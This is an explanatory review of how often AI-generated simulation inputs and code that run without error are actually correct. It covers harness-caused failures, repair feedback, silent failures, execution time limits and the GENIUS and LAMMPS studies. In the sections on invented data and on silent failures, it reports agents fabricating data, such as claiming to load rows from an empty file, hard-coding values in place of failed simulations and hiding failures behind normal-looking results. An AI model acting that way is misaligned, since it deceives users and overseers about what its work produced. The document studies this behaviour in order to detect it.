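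The way a harness starts a job can also cause errors. In *from read_namelists : error # 1*, Baltrusaitis (2009) tried to run one of Quantum ESPRESSO's test examples on four processes, and it stopped while reading its input. Kohlmeyer (2009) guessed in reply that MPI had not passed the redirected input to all nodes. A process that receives no input behaves as if the file were empty, which gives an error in the first namelist. The guide's remedy is to pass the file name with the option `-i`. Materials Square attributes several other Quantum ESPRESSO errors, such as "too many g-vectors", to the parallel set-up and advises using fewer cores. A model that sees such a message without knowing how many cores the harness used may well edit a correct input.

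Missing libraries are easier to recognise. If `pw.x` cannot open a shared library, it does not start, and Quantum ESPRESSO's developers treat this as a machine configuration problem. Disk errors are harder to recognise because the harness can cause them. The developers list three causes: a full disk, a folder without write permission, and two runs that use the same file names in the same temporary folder. Models tend to reuse conventional folder names, so a harness that runs a hundred generated inputs at once may cause file name conflicts even if each input would work alone.

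Cloud configurations depend on services outside the machine. IaC-Eval, the benchmark that Nekrasov and colleagues started from, contacted Amazon's cloud directly, so its runs needed valid credentials and were subject to rate limits and account restrictions. Nekrasov and colleagues also ran the benchmark's own reference scripts, which were supposed to be correct. Only 89 percent passed `terraform init`, which prepares a folder and downloads the required components, and only 59 percent passed `terraform plan`. A model that reproduced every reference script exactly would therefore have failed 41 percent of the tasks. Some of these failures came from real syntactic or semantic errors in the scripts, and others from missing packages.

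A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on another, even when the code is the same. Its result may depend on the time of day, a random number, the order in which other tests run or a network connection. If a harness runs a flaky test only once, the result depends partly on chance.

A few steps separate most false alarms from real errors:

1. Read the exit code, the signal and the launcher's full message. Code 127 with no simulator installed gives no verdict on the input. For signal 9, the scheduler's record may show whether the job reached its memory or time limit.
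2. Run a known-good input in the same environment, with the same account, launcher and number of processes. If it fails too, the environment needs fixing first.
3. Run the failed input again, unchanged, in an empty folder. If it now passes, something other than its text affected the result.
4. If it keeps failing, change one condition at a time, such as the time limit, the memory or the number of processes, before blaming the input.

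Quantum ESPRESSO comes with tests and examples that can serve as the known-good input. According to its developers, segmentation faults in these almost always come from the compiler, the mathematical libraries or the way they interact. But a small example won't reveal a shortage of memory, so the known-good input should be similar in size to the input in question. The reference scripts for Terraform show that it should also have passed somewhere before.

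Repeating a run is most useful for detecting faults that come and go. If an unstable network causes a failure in 10 percent of runs, independently each time, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. A full disk fails every time, so repetition on the same machine can't distinguish it from an error in the input. Some errors remain ambiguous after all four steps. The guide's explanations for an error in `cdiaghg`, a routine that solves a matrix problem, include badly placed atoms, a bad pseudopotential (the file that describes an element's inner electrons), a rare failure of the algorithm and faulty libraries. According to the guide, an error that disappears on another type of machine, or after a tiny change in the settings, is a sign of faulty libraries.

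A harness should therefore have a third verdict, besides pass and fail, for runs that did not test the input. Counting those runs as failures lowers measured executability for reasons unrelated to the model.

### How much do error messages help a model repair its code?

Repair loops depend on error messages. When a Quantum ESPRESSO input fails, the system in *GENIUS* (Soleymanibrojeni, Aydin and colleagues, 2026) gives another model the error message, the relevant documentation, the latest input and the user's original request. It would be useful to know how much the error message helps compared with knowing only that the run failed.

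Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, measured something close to this for Python. They collected 572 programming tasks, took one faulty version of the code for each, and asked five models to repair it. The models also received a description of what the code should do and some context. Only the feedback varied, and a repair counted if the new code passed the task's tests. These are the averages over the five models after one attempt:

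| Feedback | What the model received | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A fixed sentence that the code is wrong and needs fixing | 53.1% |
| "Compiler" | Messages from pylint, which analyses Python without running it | 49.2% |
| Test | Failing inputs, error traces and expected outputs | 57.9% |
| LLM-Skilled | Advice from a model that had not seen the correct code | 48.8% |
| LLM-Expert | Advice from a model that had seen the correct code | 62.9% |
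| Mixed | Minimal, compiler, test and LLM-Expert feedback together | 63.6% |

The minimal message carries about as much information as a non-zero exit code, and the models already repaired more than half of the code with it. Test results added 4.8 percentage points, or about 27 of the 572 tasks. All five models did better with test results, with gains ranging from 3.4 points for GPT-4o to 6.7 for DeepSeek-R1. The two highest figures are less relevant in practice because the feedback that produced them included advice based on the correct answer, which a user who needs the code doesn't have.

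Pylint's messages and the advice from a model that did not have the answer contained more text than the bare statement that the code was wrong, but both did worse. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the code passed too many arguments to a function. The traceback from the failing test identified the mismatch, and the model removed the extra argument. Pylint pointed to unused arguments instead, and the model's partial correction left the error in place. When Dai and colleagues repeated the feedback after each attempt, the gains became small after two or three rounds.

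Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 394 of the tasks and two of the models in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026). GPT-4o repaired 60.4 percent with test feedback and 57.5 percent with the minimal message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 66.6 percent with test feedback and 62.5 percent with the minimal message. For GPT-4o, test feedback's advantage came entirely from the harder tasks, which are based on real projects, where it repaired 42.1 percent with test feedback and 35.7 percent with the minimal message. On short, self-contained functions, the minimal message did slightly better.

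They then tried Java, with GPT-4o-mini and 50 programs containing logical errors. The model repaired 43 with the minimal message and 41 with test feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of 50 programs that did not compile, it repaired 47 with the compiler's messages and 46 with the minimal message. Lalonde and colleagues suggest that the test messages contained too little information. Most of their Java tests checked whether a condition was true. Without a custom message, such a test reports that the condition failed but not which value the program produced. GPT-4o-mini also introduced the errors, which may have made them easy for the same model to find, so the comparison with Python is loose.

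Neither experiment gave a model a traceback alone, since the Python test feedback combined error traces with expected outputs. Expected outputs show part of what the code should do, which a crash file can't, so a traceback without them may well help less than the 4.8 points suggest. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably repair more of this code with any kind of feedback. For simulation inputs, a message such as "reading namelist system" identifies the block to check, but the model still has to find the mistake much as it would with the minimal message.

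## Why do wrong programs run to the end?

Only failed runs produce crash files and error messages. Many wrong programs produce neither, because a mistake in the code stops the program only if several things happen first, and often one of them doesn't.

Testers have names for these stages. Johnson-Matthews, in *Revisiting the RIPR Model*, a set of lecture slides, defines a fault as a static defect in the software, an error as the incorrect internal state that results from it, and a failure as incorrect external behaviour. Since "error" can also mean a message on the screen, "corrupted state" is a clearer name for the internal state. Slides from George Mason University list four conditions for observing a failure:

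1. Reachability: the run executes the faulty part of the program.
2. Infection: this makes the program's state wrong.
3. Propagation: the wrong state makes some output or final state wrong.
4. Revealability: the tester observes part of what is wrong.

*Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing* (2017) added revealability to an older model that had only the other three conditions, because an automated test may not check the part of the output that is wrong.

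Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, illustrate the chain with a small function. Its first line should add 2 to x but multiplies x by 3:

```
int f(int x) {
    x = 3 * x;              // should be x = 2 + x
    if (x > 0) x = x % 4;   // remainder after division by 4
    else       x = x + 1;
    return x;
}
```

| Input | x after the first line | Correct value at that point | Returned | Correct result |
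|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

With input 1, the faulty line happens to give the right value, so the state stays correct. With input 5, the state is wrong, but 15 and 7 leave the same remainder, so the result is still right. With input 4, the function returns 0 instead of 2, which a test will catch if it checks for 2.

Every input to this function reaches the fault, but in larger programs many lines never run, especially those that handle errors. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined lines that coding agents had added to existing projects. Tests did not execute 81.0 percent of the new lines in Python's exception-handling blocks and 86.0 percent of those in Java's, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. One ordinary run would probably execute even fewer.

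A crash-only check can reveal a fault only if the corrupted state leads to an operation that isn't allowed or meets a condition that a programmer guarded against. The processor, the operating system or the language may not allow an operation, such as reading memory that belongs to another process or looking up a missing key in a Python dictionary. The calls to `errore` in Quantum ESPRESSO are examples of guards written by programmers. Neither can happen in the function above, because Java allows multiplication, addition and this remainder for every integer. The function would therefore run cleanly on all 4.3 billion possible inputs.

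### How often does the damage disappear?

Jahangirova and colleagues measured how often a corrupted state fails to reach the output. They used real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from six open-source Java projects, and generated inputs that execute the faulty lines. They then compared each faulty program with its repaired version.

In 53.8 percent of the 258,372 runs of single methods, the difference was visible outside the method. In all the others, the faulty line had not corrupted the state, so no corruption disappeared before the method finished.

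Some corruption did disappear before reaching the output in runs of a whole program, the Closure Compiler, which rewrites and shrinks JavaScript files. Of 528 runs that executed a bug, 424 changed the output file, 60 (11.4 percent) corrupted the program's state without changing the output, and 44 did neither. The 11.4 percent is a shaky estimate because 41 of the 60 runs came from a single bug. Defects4J also contains only bugs that some test can expose, which favours faults that propagate.

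Even so, a corrupted state usually reached the output in this study. If that is also true of generated programs, most silent failures produce wrong output that someone who knew what to expect could detect.

### A rod at the wrong temperature

A small simulation shows how little a solver needs in order to finish. Take a rod of length 1 that produces heat evenly along its length, while both ends stay at temperature 0. Once the temperature u has stopped changing, it satisfies

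−k u″ = q, with u(0) = u(1) = 0,

where k is the conductivity and q is the heat produced per unit of length. Integrating twice and using the two end values gives

u(x) = q x (1 − x) / (2k),

so the temperature at the midpoint is q/(8k). For k = 1 and q = 8, it is exactly 1.

The following Python program divides the rod into 100 intervals, replaces the second derivative with differences between neighbouring points, and solves the resulting 99 linear equations:

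```python
import numpy as np

k, q, n = 1.0, 8.0, 100        # conductivity, heat source, intervals
h = 1 / n
T = 2*np.eye(n-1) - np.eye(n-1, k=1) - np.eye(n-1, k=-1)
u = np.linalg.solve(k / h**2 * T, q * np.ones(n-1))
print(u[n//2 - 1])             # temperature at the midpoint
```

Apart from rounding, it prints 1. A model could easily have made one of these mistakes instead:

| Version | Equation solved | Midpoint temperature | Exit code |
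|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −u″ = 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Source left out | −u″ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign error | u″ = 8 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong conductivity, k = 2 | −2u″ = 8 | 0.5 | 0 |

All four versions solve normally. The function `np.linalg.solve` raises an exception if it detects a singular matrix, which means the equations have no unique solution. The source q is not part of the matrix, so no value of q can make the matrix singular. The conductivity k only scales the matrix, so of the values anyone is likely to write, only k = 0 stops the program.

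Checking the solver's accuracy wouldn't catch these errors, because it solves the wrong equations just as accurately as the right ones. Each wrong version runs the faulty code, enters a wrong state and prints a wrong temperature, but someone has to know that the answer should be 1 to notice.

Two mistakes can even cancel. With q = 16 and k = 2, the midpoint temperature is 1 again, and every other temperature along the rod is also correct, because the temperatures depend only on q/k. But the heat flowing out at each end is q/2, which is now 8 instead of 4. This version would pass a comparison of temperatures, yet anyone who used it to size a cooling system would make it twice as large as necessary.

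### Arithmetic that carries on

Under the usual standard for floating-point numbers, an invalid operation such as 0/0 produces the special value NaN ("not a number"), and by default the program continues. Plain Python raises an exception for this division, but NumPy, the numerical library in the example above, prints a warning and carries on. Nearly all further arithmetic with NaN gives NaN again. Comparisons such as "greater than" are always false, which can disable a check that a programmer deliberately put in:

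```python
if residual > 1e-6:
    sys.exit(1)
```

If `residual` is NaN, the condition is false and the script continues as if the calculation had converged. Writing `if not residual <= 1e-6` would catch the NaN.

Fixed-size integers wrap around when a result is too large. Java's `int` type holds values up to 2,147,483,647, and Java subtracts multiples of 2³² from a larger product until it fits. A program that uses an `int` to count the cells in a 50,000 by 50,000 grid gets −1,794,967,296, and Java throws an exception if the program asks for an array of that length. For a 70,000 by 70,000 grid, the program gets 605,032,704 instead of 4.9 billion. This is a legal array length, so the program may run for hours on about an eighth of the grid.

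### Legal values with the wrong meaning

Default values can hide a missing or misspelled setting. Suppose the heat program reads its heat source from an input file with `settings.get("source", 0.0)`, which returns 0 if the setting is missing. If a model writes `sources: 8` in the file, the program ignores the line and the rod stays cold. With `settings["source"]`, Python would have raised an exception.

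A mistake in units replaces one number with another of the same type. Python's `math.sin(90)` returns 0.894 because the function takes radians, whereas the sine of 90 degrees is 1. If someone enters 25, meaning degrees Celsius, into a simulator that takes kelvin, it will accept the value and simulate a material close to absolute zero. If they had entered −25, a simple check for negative values would have stopped the run.

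A configuration file can contain only legal values and still produce a working system that isn't the one the user wanted. For example, Terraform accepts both `publicly_accessible = true` and `publicly_accessible = false` for a database on Amazon's cloud. If the user asked for a private database and the model wrote `true`, Terraform creates a public one and exits with code 0. It can't detect the mistake because the user's request isn't in the file.

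Data analysis has the same problem. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), language models wrote scripts to prepare data from a study that surveyed people repeatedly over the years. The weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, wrote scripts that ran without warnings and produced variables that looked well formed. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the reference data revealed the mistakes. The data prepared by the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave the same coefficients as the reference data in all six regressions run as a check.

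*Fail Loudly* (2026) audited 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent, scored zero on one of three benchmarks. In 405 of them (69.8 percent), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure. DS-STAR repeatedly checks its plans against its code and the results of running it, so it probably repaired many crashes, which would raise the share of silent failures among the runs that still scored zero.

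### Searches that find nothing

A query that matches no data usually runs without an error. If a table uses the country code "GB" and a script adds up the sales for "UK", the Python library pandas returns a total of 0. An empty result can also pass a later check. For example, `all(t < 400 for t in temperatures)` is true if the list of temperatures is empty.

Sometimes the value that means "not found" is also a usable value. Python's `find` returns the position of a piece of text, or −1 if the text isn't there. The expression `line[line.find("=") + 1:]` should return whatever follows the equals sign. On a line without one, the slice starts at −1 + 1, which is 0, so the expression returns the whole line.

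An exit code of 0 can mislead coding agents too. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes an agent that was fixing a bug in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. It tried to edit the source code with `sed`, a tool that replaces text matching a pattern. The pattern was malformed and matched nothing, so `sed` left the file unchanged and returned 0. The tests then ran without the fix and kept failing, so the agent concluded that its idea for the fix was wrong and switched to a worse one.

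### Discarded exceptions

In the cases so far, nothing detected the problem. A program can also detect a problem and then throw the information away. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, give an example that Claude Code added to ArchiveBox, a tool for archiving web pages:

```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

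If the file is missing or damaged, Python raises an exception, the last two lines discard it, and the program continues without the data. A developer fixed this one within hours.

Liu and colleagues ran automatic code checkers on files before and after each of 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) by five coding assistants in 6,299 public repositories, and counted the new problems. The most common was overly broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5 percent of all problems and 14.9 percent of those in Python. The rule also flags handlers that catch too many kinds of exception but report them properly, so not all of these cases are silent failures.

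Liu and colleagues had no human code for comparison, which makes it harder to establish whether models do this more than people. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 human files, matched by language and size. A scanner flagged 263 exception-handling problems in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. Parris proposes that models learn to avoid crashes during training because the people who rate their code penalise a crash more than a wrong result.

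That explanation is plausible but untested, because Parris did not compare models before and after such training. Parris also designed the scanner to look for the patterns that the hypothesis predicts, and some results changed between samples. In a pilot with 300 AI-written and 300 human-written Python files, the two groups had about the same number of severe findings per file, 0.11 for AI and 0.12 for people. In the larger comparison, AI files had 0.293 and human files had 0.129. AI files had more exception-handling problems in both samples, so that result is firmer.

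### Invented data

A model can go beyond discarding an exception and give the program substitute data to work on. Jamie Twiss, who heads the lending-analytics company Carrington Labs, tested this for an article in IEEE Spectrum, *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (January 2026). Twiss wrote a Python script that tries to add 1 to a column that doesn't exist in the data, and sent the resulting error message to nine versions of ChatGPT. Each version had ten attempts to fix the error and was told to return only code.

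The data were missing, so no change to the code could have fixed the problem. GPT-4.1 printed the names of the existing columns in nine of its ten attempts, so that the user could look for the missing one. GPT-5 instead added 1 to the row number in all ten of its attempts. Its code runs, but it fills the new column with numbers unrelated to what the user wanted. The test used one script, and the instruction to return only code discouraged the models from explaining the problem. Both models are also well behind current models.

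*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tested similar behaviour more systematically, using research tasks that lacked something essential. In three scenarios the source file was empty, and every model invented data and delivered a substantive report. One file had nine column headings and no rows, but Claude reported loading 2,400 rows and gave statistics for them, such as a bearing temperature of 62.3 °C. Seven other scenarios required a call to a real outside service, and six of the seven models replaced it with a simulated one.

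The trigger can also be an ordinary crash. In *PRBench* (2026), agents try to reproduce physics papers. Several agents wrote plausible simulation code that then failed or ran too slowly. They filled the output files using simplified formulas, fixed values or fitted curves instead of looking for the cause. In one case, the scripts that drew the figures bypassed the simulation and used exponential decay formulas with hard-coded constants. Several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

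Invented data of this kind sometimes leave a trace in the code. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on agents for the earth sciences, reports that after a failed download, agents used random-number generators to fill variables whose names suggested model output. The system now has a checker that reads the code and blocks this pattern, which it has already caught in practice.

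## How far must a program run before it counts as having run?

Some mistakes stop a program only after it has run for a while. A misspelled setting can end a simulation in its first second, while a time step that is too long may cause no visible problem for hours. Whether a generated file "runs" therefore depends on the execution window, the time or number of steps the program gets before the harness records a result.

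"It runs" can mean that the program parsed the file, accepted it in a dry run, started work without an error, finished, or finished and converged. A dry run prepares a job and then stops. According to Quantum ESPRESSO's *Input File Description*, `pw.x` does this if the input sets `nstep` to 0, which is a quick way to check an input. Kubernetes, which runs software on a cluster of machines, has a similar option. The command `kubectl apply` sends the cluster a file describing the software to run. With `--dry-run=server` added, the cluster checks the file but doesn't act on it.

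Each stage can expose mistakes that the stage before it could not:

| Stage reached | Mistake in a `pw.x` input | Mistake in a Kubernetes file |
|---|---|---|
| Parsed | A misspelled variable | A tab used for indentation |
| Accepted in a dry run | Two atoms in the same place | A missing required field |
| Started without an error | A faulty pseudopotential that makes the first matrix problem unsolvable | The name of a software image that doesn't exist |
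| Finished | A starting cell so large that it shrinks until `pw.x` has to stop | No equivalent for a web service, which should keep running |
| Finished and converged | A mixing setting with which the SCF cycle never settles | A readiness check on the wrong port, so the service never counts as ready |

The stage that an exit code describes depends on the command the harness runs. `kubectl apply` returns 0 as soon as the cluster has stored the description, so a file with a misspelled image name gets a 0 even though the software never starts. `kubectl rollout status` waits until the new copies are ready and returns an error if they make no progress for a set time, ten minutes by default. In Terraform, `plan` can accept a storage bucket whose name another customer already uses, and only `apply` reveals the conflict. Even `apply` can return 0 for a new server whose start-up script then fails.

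### Sixty seconds of Quantum ESPRESSO

GENIUS, the system by Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues that writes `pw.x` inputs from requests in ordinary language, shows how much the window matters. They collected more than 400 requests from independent chemists and physicists who run this kind of simulation with other packages, and selected 295 after checking that the materials were in two crystal databases. GENIUS takes the atomic positions from these databases, so the models don't have to invent them. It also looks up relevant settings in a graph of 247 parameters and their dependencies, and a model then writes the input file.

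GENIUS ran each input with `pw.x` version 7.2 for at most 60 seconds. An input counted as a success if `pw.x` could parse and validate it in that time without crashing. After a crash, the repair loop used three models in turn: DBRX, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each new model started again from the original template, without the earlier attempts.

Of the 295 inputs, 42 (14.2 percent) passed at the first attempt. The repair loop recovered 193 of the other 253 (76.3 percent), which makes 235 in all, or 79.7 percent:

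0.142 + (1 − 0.142) × 0.763 ≈ 0.797

Without GENIUS, the models produced hardly any valid inputs. All three models are from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better.

The 79.7 percent also depends on when the loop gives up. Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues fitted a curve to the percentage of successes at each attempt, where x = 0 is the first attempt:

S(x) = 11.1 e^(−0.46x) + 7.0

They interpret the 7 percent as the success probability that remains after many retries, and conclude that most recoverable errors disappear within the first three attempts. But the curve starts at 18 percent, which matches 42 of the 235 successes, not of the 295 requests, and its values for the first attempt and nine retries add up to almost exactly 100. The percentages are therefore almost certainly shares of the successes. If so, the first three retries produced only about 83 of the 193 repairs, and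 the ninth still fixed about 17 of the 77 requests that had failed until then. That is 22 percent, compared with 13 percent for the first retry. The rise may be because the last retries went to the strongest model. A tenth retry would probably have raised executability above 80 percent.

Under the 60-second criterion, a calculation still running at the limit counts as a success, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 235 had finished. In its main example, a user asks for the resting positions of the atoms in a two-dimensional sheet of palladium disulfide, calculated with B3LYP, a method that includes a term called exact exchange, which is slow to compute. `pw.x` first converges an SCF cycle without that term and adds it afterwards, so a 60-second run may never reach the part the user specifically requested.

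The input file for this example, printed in full by Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues, also contains two choices an expert would probably question. It samples two points in the direction perpendicular to the sheet, where one is normally enough because there is only vacuum between the sheet and its periodic copies. It also combines a pseudopotential made for the PBE approximation with one made for PBEsol. Neither choice makes `pw.x` crash, in the first minute or later.

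### From "run to completion" to "early execution validation"

The GENIUS paper exists as a preprint and as an article in *Communications Materials* (2026). Both report 42, 193 and 235 successes, so they almost certainly describe the same runs, but they describe them differently.

In the preprint's abstract, Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues wrote that GENIUS produces inputs that "run to completion" in about 80 percent of cases. Their methods section defined a valid input as one whose simulation completes successfully, shown by exit code 0 and no CRASH file, and didn't mention a time limit. In the journal version's abstract, they wrote instead that the inputs "pass early execution validation", and they gave a 60-second limit in the methods section.

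The two definitions can give opposite results. If a harness kills a sound calculation after 60 seconds, the process doesn't return 0, so the calculation fails under the preprint's definition and passes under the journal's. The preprint also treats the exit code and the CRASH file as if they always agreed. An unconverged SCF cycle returns 2 in the list of exit codes Giannozzi quoted in 2016, but it doesn't cause the kind of error that writes a CRASH file.

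Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues also changed the conclusion. In the preprint, they claimed successful execution on the first attempt about 80 percent of the time, although their own count was 14.2 percent, and said that GENIUS substantially improves productivity. In the journal version, they drop both claims and add that the metric doesn't by itself establish that the workflow is scientifically optimal, that it is the only one an expert would have chosen, or that GENIUS makes its users more productive than working by hand. They leave these questions to future studies with human users.

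The journal received the paper in May 2025 and accepted it in April 2026, so referees may well have asked for the more careful wording. The article doesn't give a reason for the change. Both versions describe a first-attempt success as reaching "a correct protocol", but running for a minute without a crash can't show that a protocol is correct.

### Why stop early?

Short test runs are common. Holbrook and colleagues stopped LAMMPS after 10 steps, and MooseBench, a benchmark for MOOSE inputs, uses a 2-second criterion. The main argument for short runs is that bad inputs often fail quickly. Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues use `pw.x` to check whether an input can be executed, and note that malformed or inconsistent inputs typically fail while the program reads them or soon afterwards. A longer run would give the same result for those inputs.

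The other argument is computing time. The 235 successful runs in GENIUS took at most 235 minutes of `pw.x` time. If each calculation needed 12 hours to finish, running them one after another would take almost 118 days. Some would then fail late and go back to the repair loop, adding more time.

Both arguments support a short first check, but neither justifies making it the only check. A harness can reject malformed inputs within a minute, then run a random sample of the rest to completion. Thirty 12-hour calculations would take 15 days on one machine, or one night on thirty machines, and would give at least a rough estimate of how many inputs finish and converge.

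The way a harness stops the first check affects how much work the second has to repeat. `pw.x` has a setting, `max_seconds`, that makes it shut down cleanly after a set time. According to Quantum ESPRESSO, a later job can restart from a calculation stopped this way, so it doesn't have to repeat the first minute. If the harness kills the calculation instead, the later job has to start from the beginning.

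Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues suggest that a person confirm ambiguous choices, such as the treatment of spin or the density of sample points, before sending production runs that need a lot of computing time to the cluster. They didn't use this step in the benchmark because all the runs were short.

### What a short window misses

Some calculations begin well and diverge later. The heated rod from the previous section can show this if the program follows the temperature over time instead of solving for the final state. At each time step Δt, it updates the temperature at every point i from its neighbours:

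new uᵢ = uᵢ + r (uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁) + q Δt, with r = k Δt / h²

This method is stable only if r is at most 1/2. With k = 1 and a spacing of h = 0.01, the time step can be at most 0.00005. Suppose that a model writes 0.00006, so that r = 0.6, and the rod starts at temperature 0 with q = 8:

| Steps | Temperatures along the rod | Exit code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Between 0 and 0.0048, coolest near the ends | 0 |
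| 100 | Tens of millions in places, alternating between positive and negative | 0 |
| 10,000 | NaN everywhere | 0 |

After 10 steps the result looks right, and the midpoint temperature of 0.0048 is right. The error starts at the ends and grows by a factor of up to 1.4 per step, until the numbers become too large for the computer to represent a little after step 2,100. A NumPy program prints warnings and keeps running. Many simulators would crash, for example because an atom has left the simulated region, and with those simulators a full run would catch a mistake that a 10-step run misses.

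Confusing two units of time can produce such a time step. `pw.x` measures time in Rydberg atomic units, but the Quantum ESPRESSO documentation warns that the related program CP uses Hartree units, which are half as long. A model that copies the number from a CP input into a `pw.x` input doubles the time step.

A short window can't establish convergence either, unless the calculation converges within it. When `pw.x` searches for the resting positions of atoms, it takes up to 50 steps by default, and problems can appear at any of them. AiiDA's *Workflow logic* lists separate codes for several of these problems, including an SCF cycle that fails partway through the search (510) and a search that gets stuck (520). The exit code may not reveal them even after a full run, because a default build of `pw.x` now returns 0 when a calculation doesn't converge.

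Even "converged" needs a definition, because the generated file can set the threshold, and a looser threshold is easier to meet but gives a less accurate result. By default, `pw.x` treats a relaxation as converged when the total energy changes by less than 0.0001 Rydberg between two steps and the forces on the atoms are also small. The energy threshold applies to the whole system, so it allows a change of 0.00005 Rydberg per atom for 2 atoms but only 0.000001 for 100.

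A calculation can also meet its threshold with too few electron states or too coarse a grid, so AiiDA checks calculations that have already ended with code 0. If the highest electron state has an occupation above 0.005, there were too few states, and AiiDA adds at least four and restarts the calculation. When the crystal's cell can change shape, AiiDA also checks whether the plane waves and sample points chosen for the old cell still suit the new one, and repeats the relaxation if they don't.

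Researchers run convergence tests, which repeat a calculation with increasingly demanding settings, to see whether a finer grid would change the answer. A single short run can't show this, even if it finishes without errors. DREAMS, a system described on the University of Michigan's website, generates scripts for these tests and has a separate agent that diagnoses failed calculations.

A program can also run out of memory late in a run. Suppose a script keeps the result of every step in a list, and each result takes 10 megabytes. After 10 steps it has used only 100 megabytes, but on a machine with 64 gigabytes it fails after about 6,400 steps. Similarly, if a Kubernetes file sets the memory limit too low, the service can start normally, and the system can kill it later when enough users arrive.

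### What a report of executability should state

A percentage of inputs that "run" is hard to interpret without these facts:

- The program and its version, how it was compiled if that affects the exit code, and the machine. A window in seconds covers less work on a slower machine. If preparation takes 10 seconds and each step 5, a 60-second window covers 10 steps, but on a machine four times slower it covers only one.
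- The stage that an input had to reach, and the signals that counted as success or failure, such as the exit code, the crash file or a line in the output.
- The length of the window, and the verdict on a run that was still going when it ended.
- The success rate at the first attempt, separately from the rate after repairs, with the maximum number of retries.
- The number of requests, which ones the researchers excluded, and how they counted failures caused by the machine.
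- How many runs finished and how many converged, at least for a random sample.

Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues report most of these facts for GENIUS, but they don't say which machine ran the calculations or how many of the 235 finished and converged.

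## How often is generated input that runs also correct?

Executability is easy to measure, and some studies measure little else. The success rate of GENIUS, for example, counts every `pw.x` input that survived a minute, right or wrong. To find out how often a clean run misleads, researchers have to count two things for the same set of inputs: how many ran and how many were correct. In most of these studies an input has to run to count as correct, so

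share correct among those that ran = number correct / number that ran.

If 80 of 100 generated inputs run and 60 of those are correct, 75 percent of the inputs that run are correct. The other 20 are silent failures, which run without an error but are incorrect.

In *Fail Loudly*, 69.8 percent of DS-STAR's failures were silent. That figure leaves out every run that DS-STAR got right, so it doesn't measure how often a normal-looking result is correct. If an agent gets 90 of 100 tasks right, fails visibly on 3 and fails silently on 7, then 70 percent of its failures are silent, but 93 percent of its normal-looking results (90 of 97) are correct.

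### Three LAMMPS tasks

Holbrook and colleagues measured both rates on three tasks of increasing difficulty. The first was to simulate an aluminium crystal settling at room temperature and pressure. The second was to simulate a nickel crystal heated steadily from 300 to 2,500 kelvin, well past its melting point. The third was to simulate a niobium projectile crossing a 1.5-nanometre gap and hitting a niobium target at 2 kilometres per second. Eight models, from GPT-4o (August 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), wrote ten scripts for each task, 240 in all.

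A parser checked the syntax of each script, and LAMMPS then ran it for 10 steps. Each script that ran was checked against a list written for its prompt, with a target value and a tolerance for each physical setting, such as atom spacing, box size and boundaries, temperature, pressure, time step and run length. "Correct" here means that the script describes the requested simulation. The checklist doesn't cover the results of a full run.

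Of the 80 aluminium scripts, 61 ran as written and 58 were correct. For nickel, 26 ran and 23 were correct. For niobium, 11 ran and only 1, by GPT-5, was correct. The share of running scripts that were correct was therefore 95 percent for aluminium, 88 percent for nickel and 9 percent for niobium. Because only 11 niobium scripts ran, the true share for niobium could be as high as about 40 percent, which is still far below the other two.

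Many scripts failed at the command that sets the potential, the formula for the forces between atoms. To check for other errors, Holbrook and colleagues replaced the potential with a null one, `pair_style zero`, which calculates no forces, and ran the scripts again. Another 39 scripts then ran, and 23 of them met all the other criteria. The paper's summary by prompt has higher execution rates (67, 57 and 13 of 80) because it includes scripts that ran only with the null potential. None of Claude Opus 4's ten nickel scripts ran as written, but all ten ran with the null potential and eight were otherwise correct. A common mistake was writing `eam` instead of `eam/alloy`. The two styles read different file formats, so LAMMPS usually stops when it reads the file.

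LAMMPS is much less likely to report an error when a number is wrong. The niobium prompt gives distances in a mixture of nanometres and lattice spacings, but the scripts use ångströms and picoseconds. Models often wrote the projectile's speed as 2000, the value in metres per second, instead of 20, which would make it travel at 200 kilometres per second. Others got the gap wrong, reversed the set-up or left the target out of the box. The nickel prompt allows a similar mistake. The heating rate is 2,200 kelvin divided by the simulated time, which is the number of steps multiplied by the time step. If a model halves the time step without doubling the number of steps, the nickel heats up twice as fast, and LAMMPS still accepts the script.

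Experts checked the scripts of the five older models by hand. An automatic checker scored those of the three newest, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and no expert has confirmed these scores. On the aluminium and nickel prompts, the experts accepted 40 of the 46 scripts that ran, and the automatic checker accepted all 41 that ran. The newer models may be better, or the checker may have been too lenient, in which case the 95 and 88 percent are somewhat too high. Holbrook and colleagues warn that automatic checking can't reliably tell correct scripts from incorrect ones, because a script can be right or wrong in many ways.

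Of the newest models' scripts, 56 percent ran as written and 46 percent were correct, compared with 32 percent and 27 percent for the older models. Among the scripts that ran, the share that were correct barely changed, at 82 percent for the newest models and 85 percent for the older ones. One reason is that nine of the newest models' niobium scripts ran, but none of those nine were correct.

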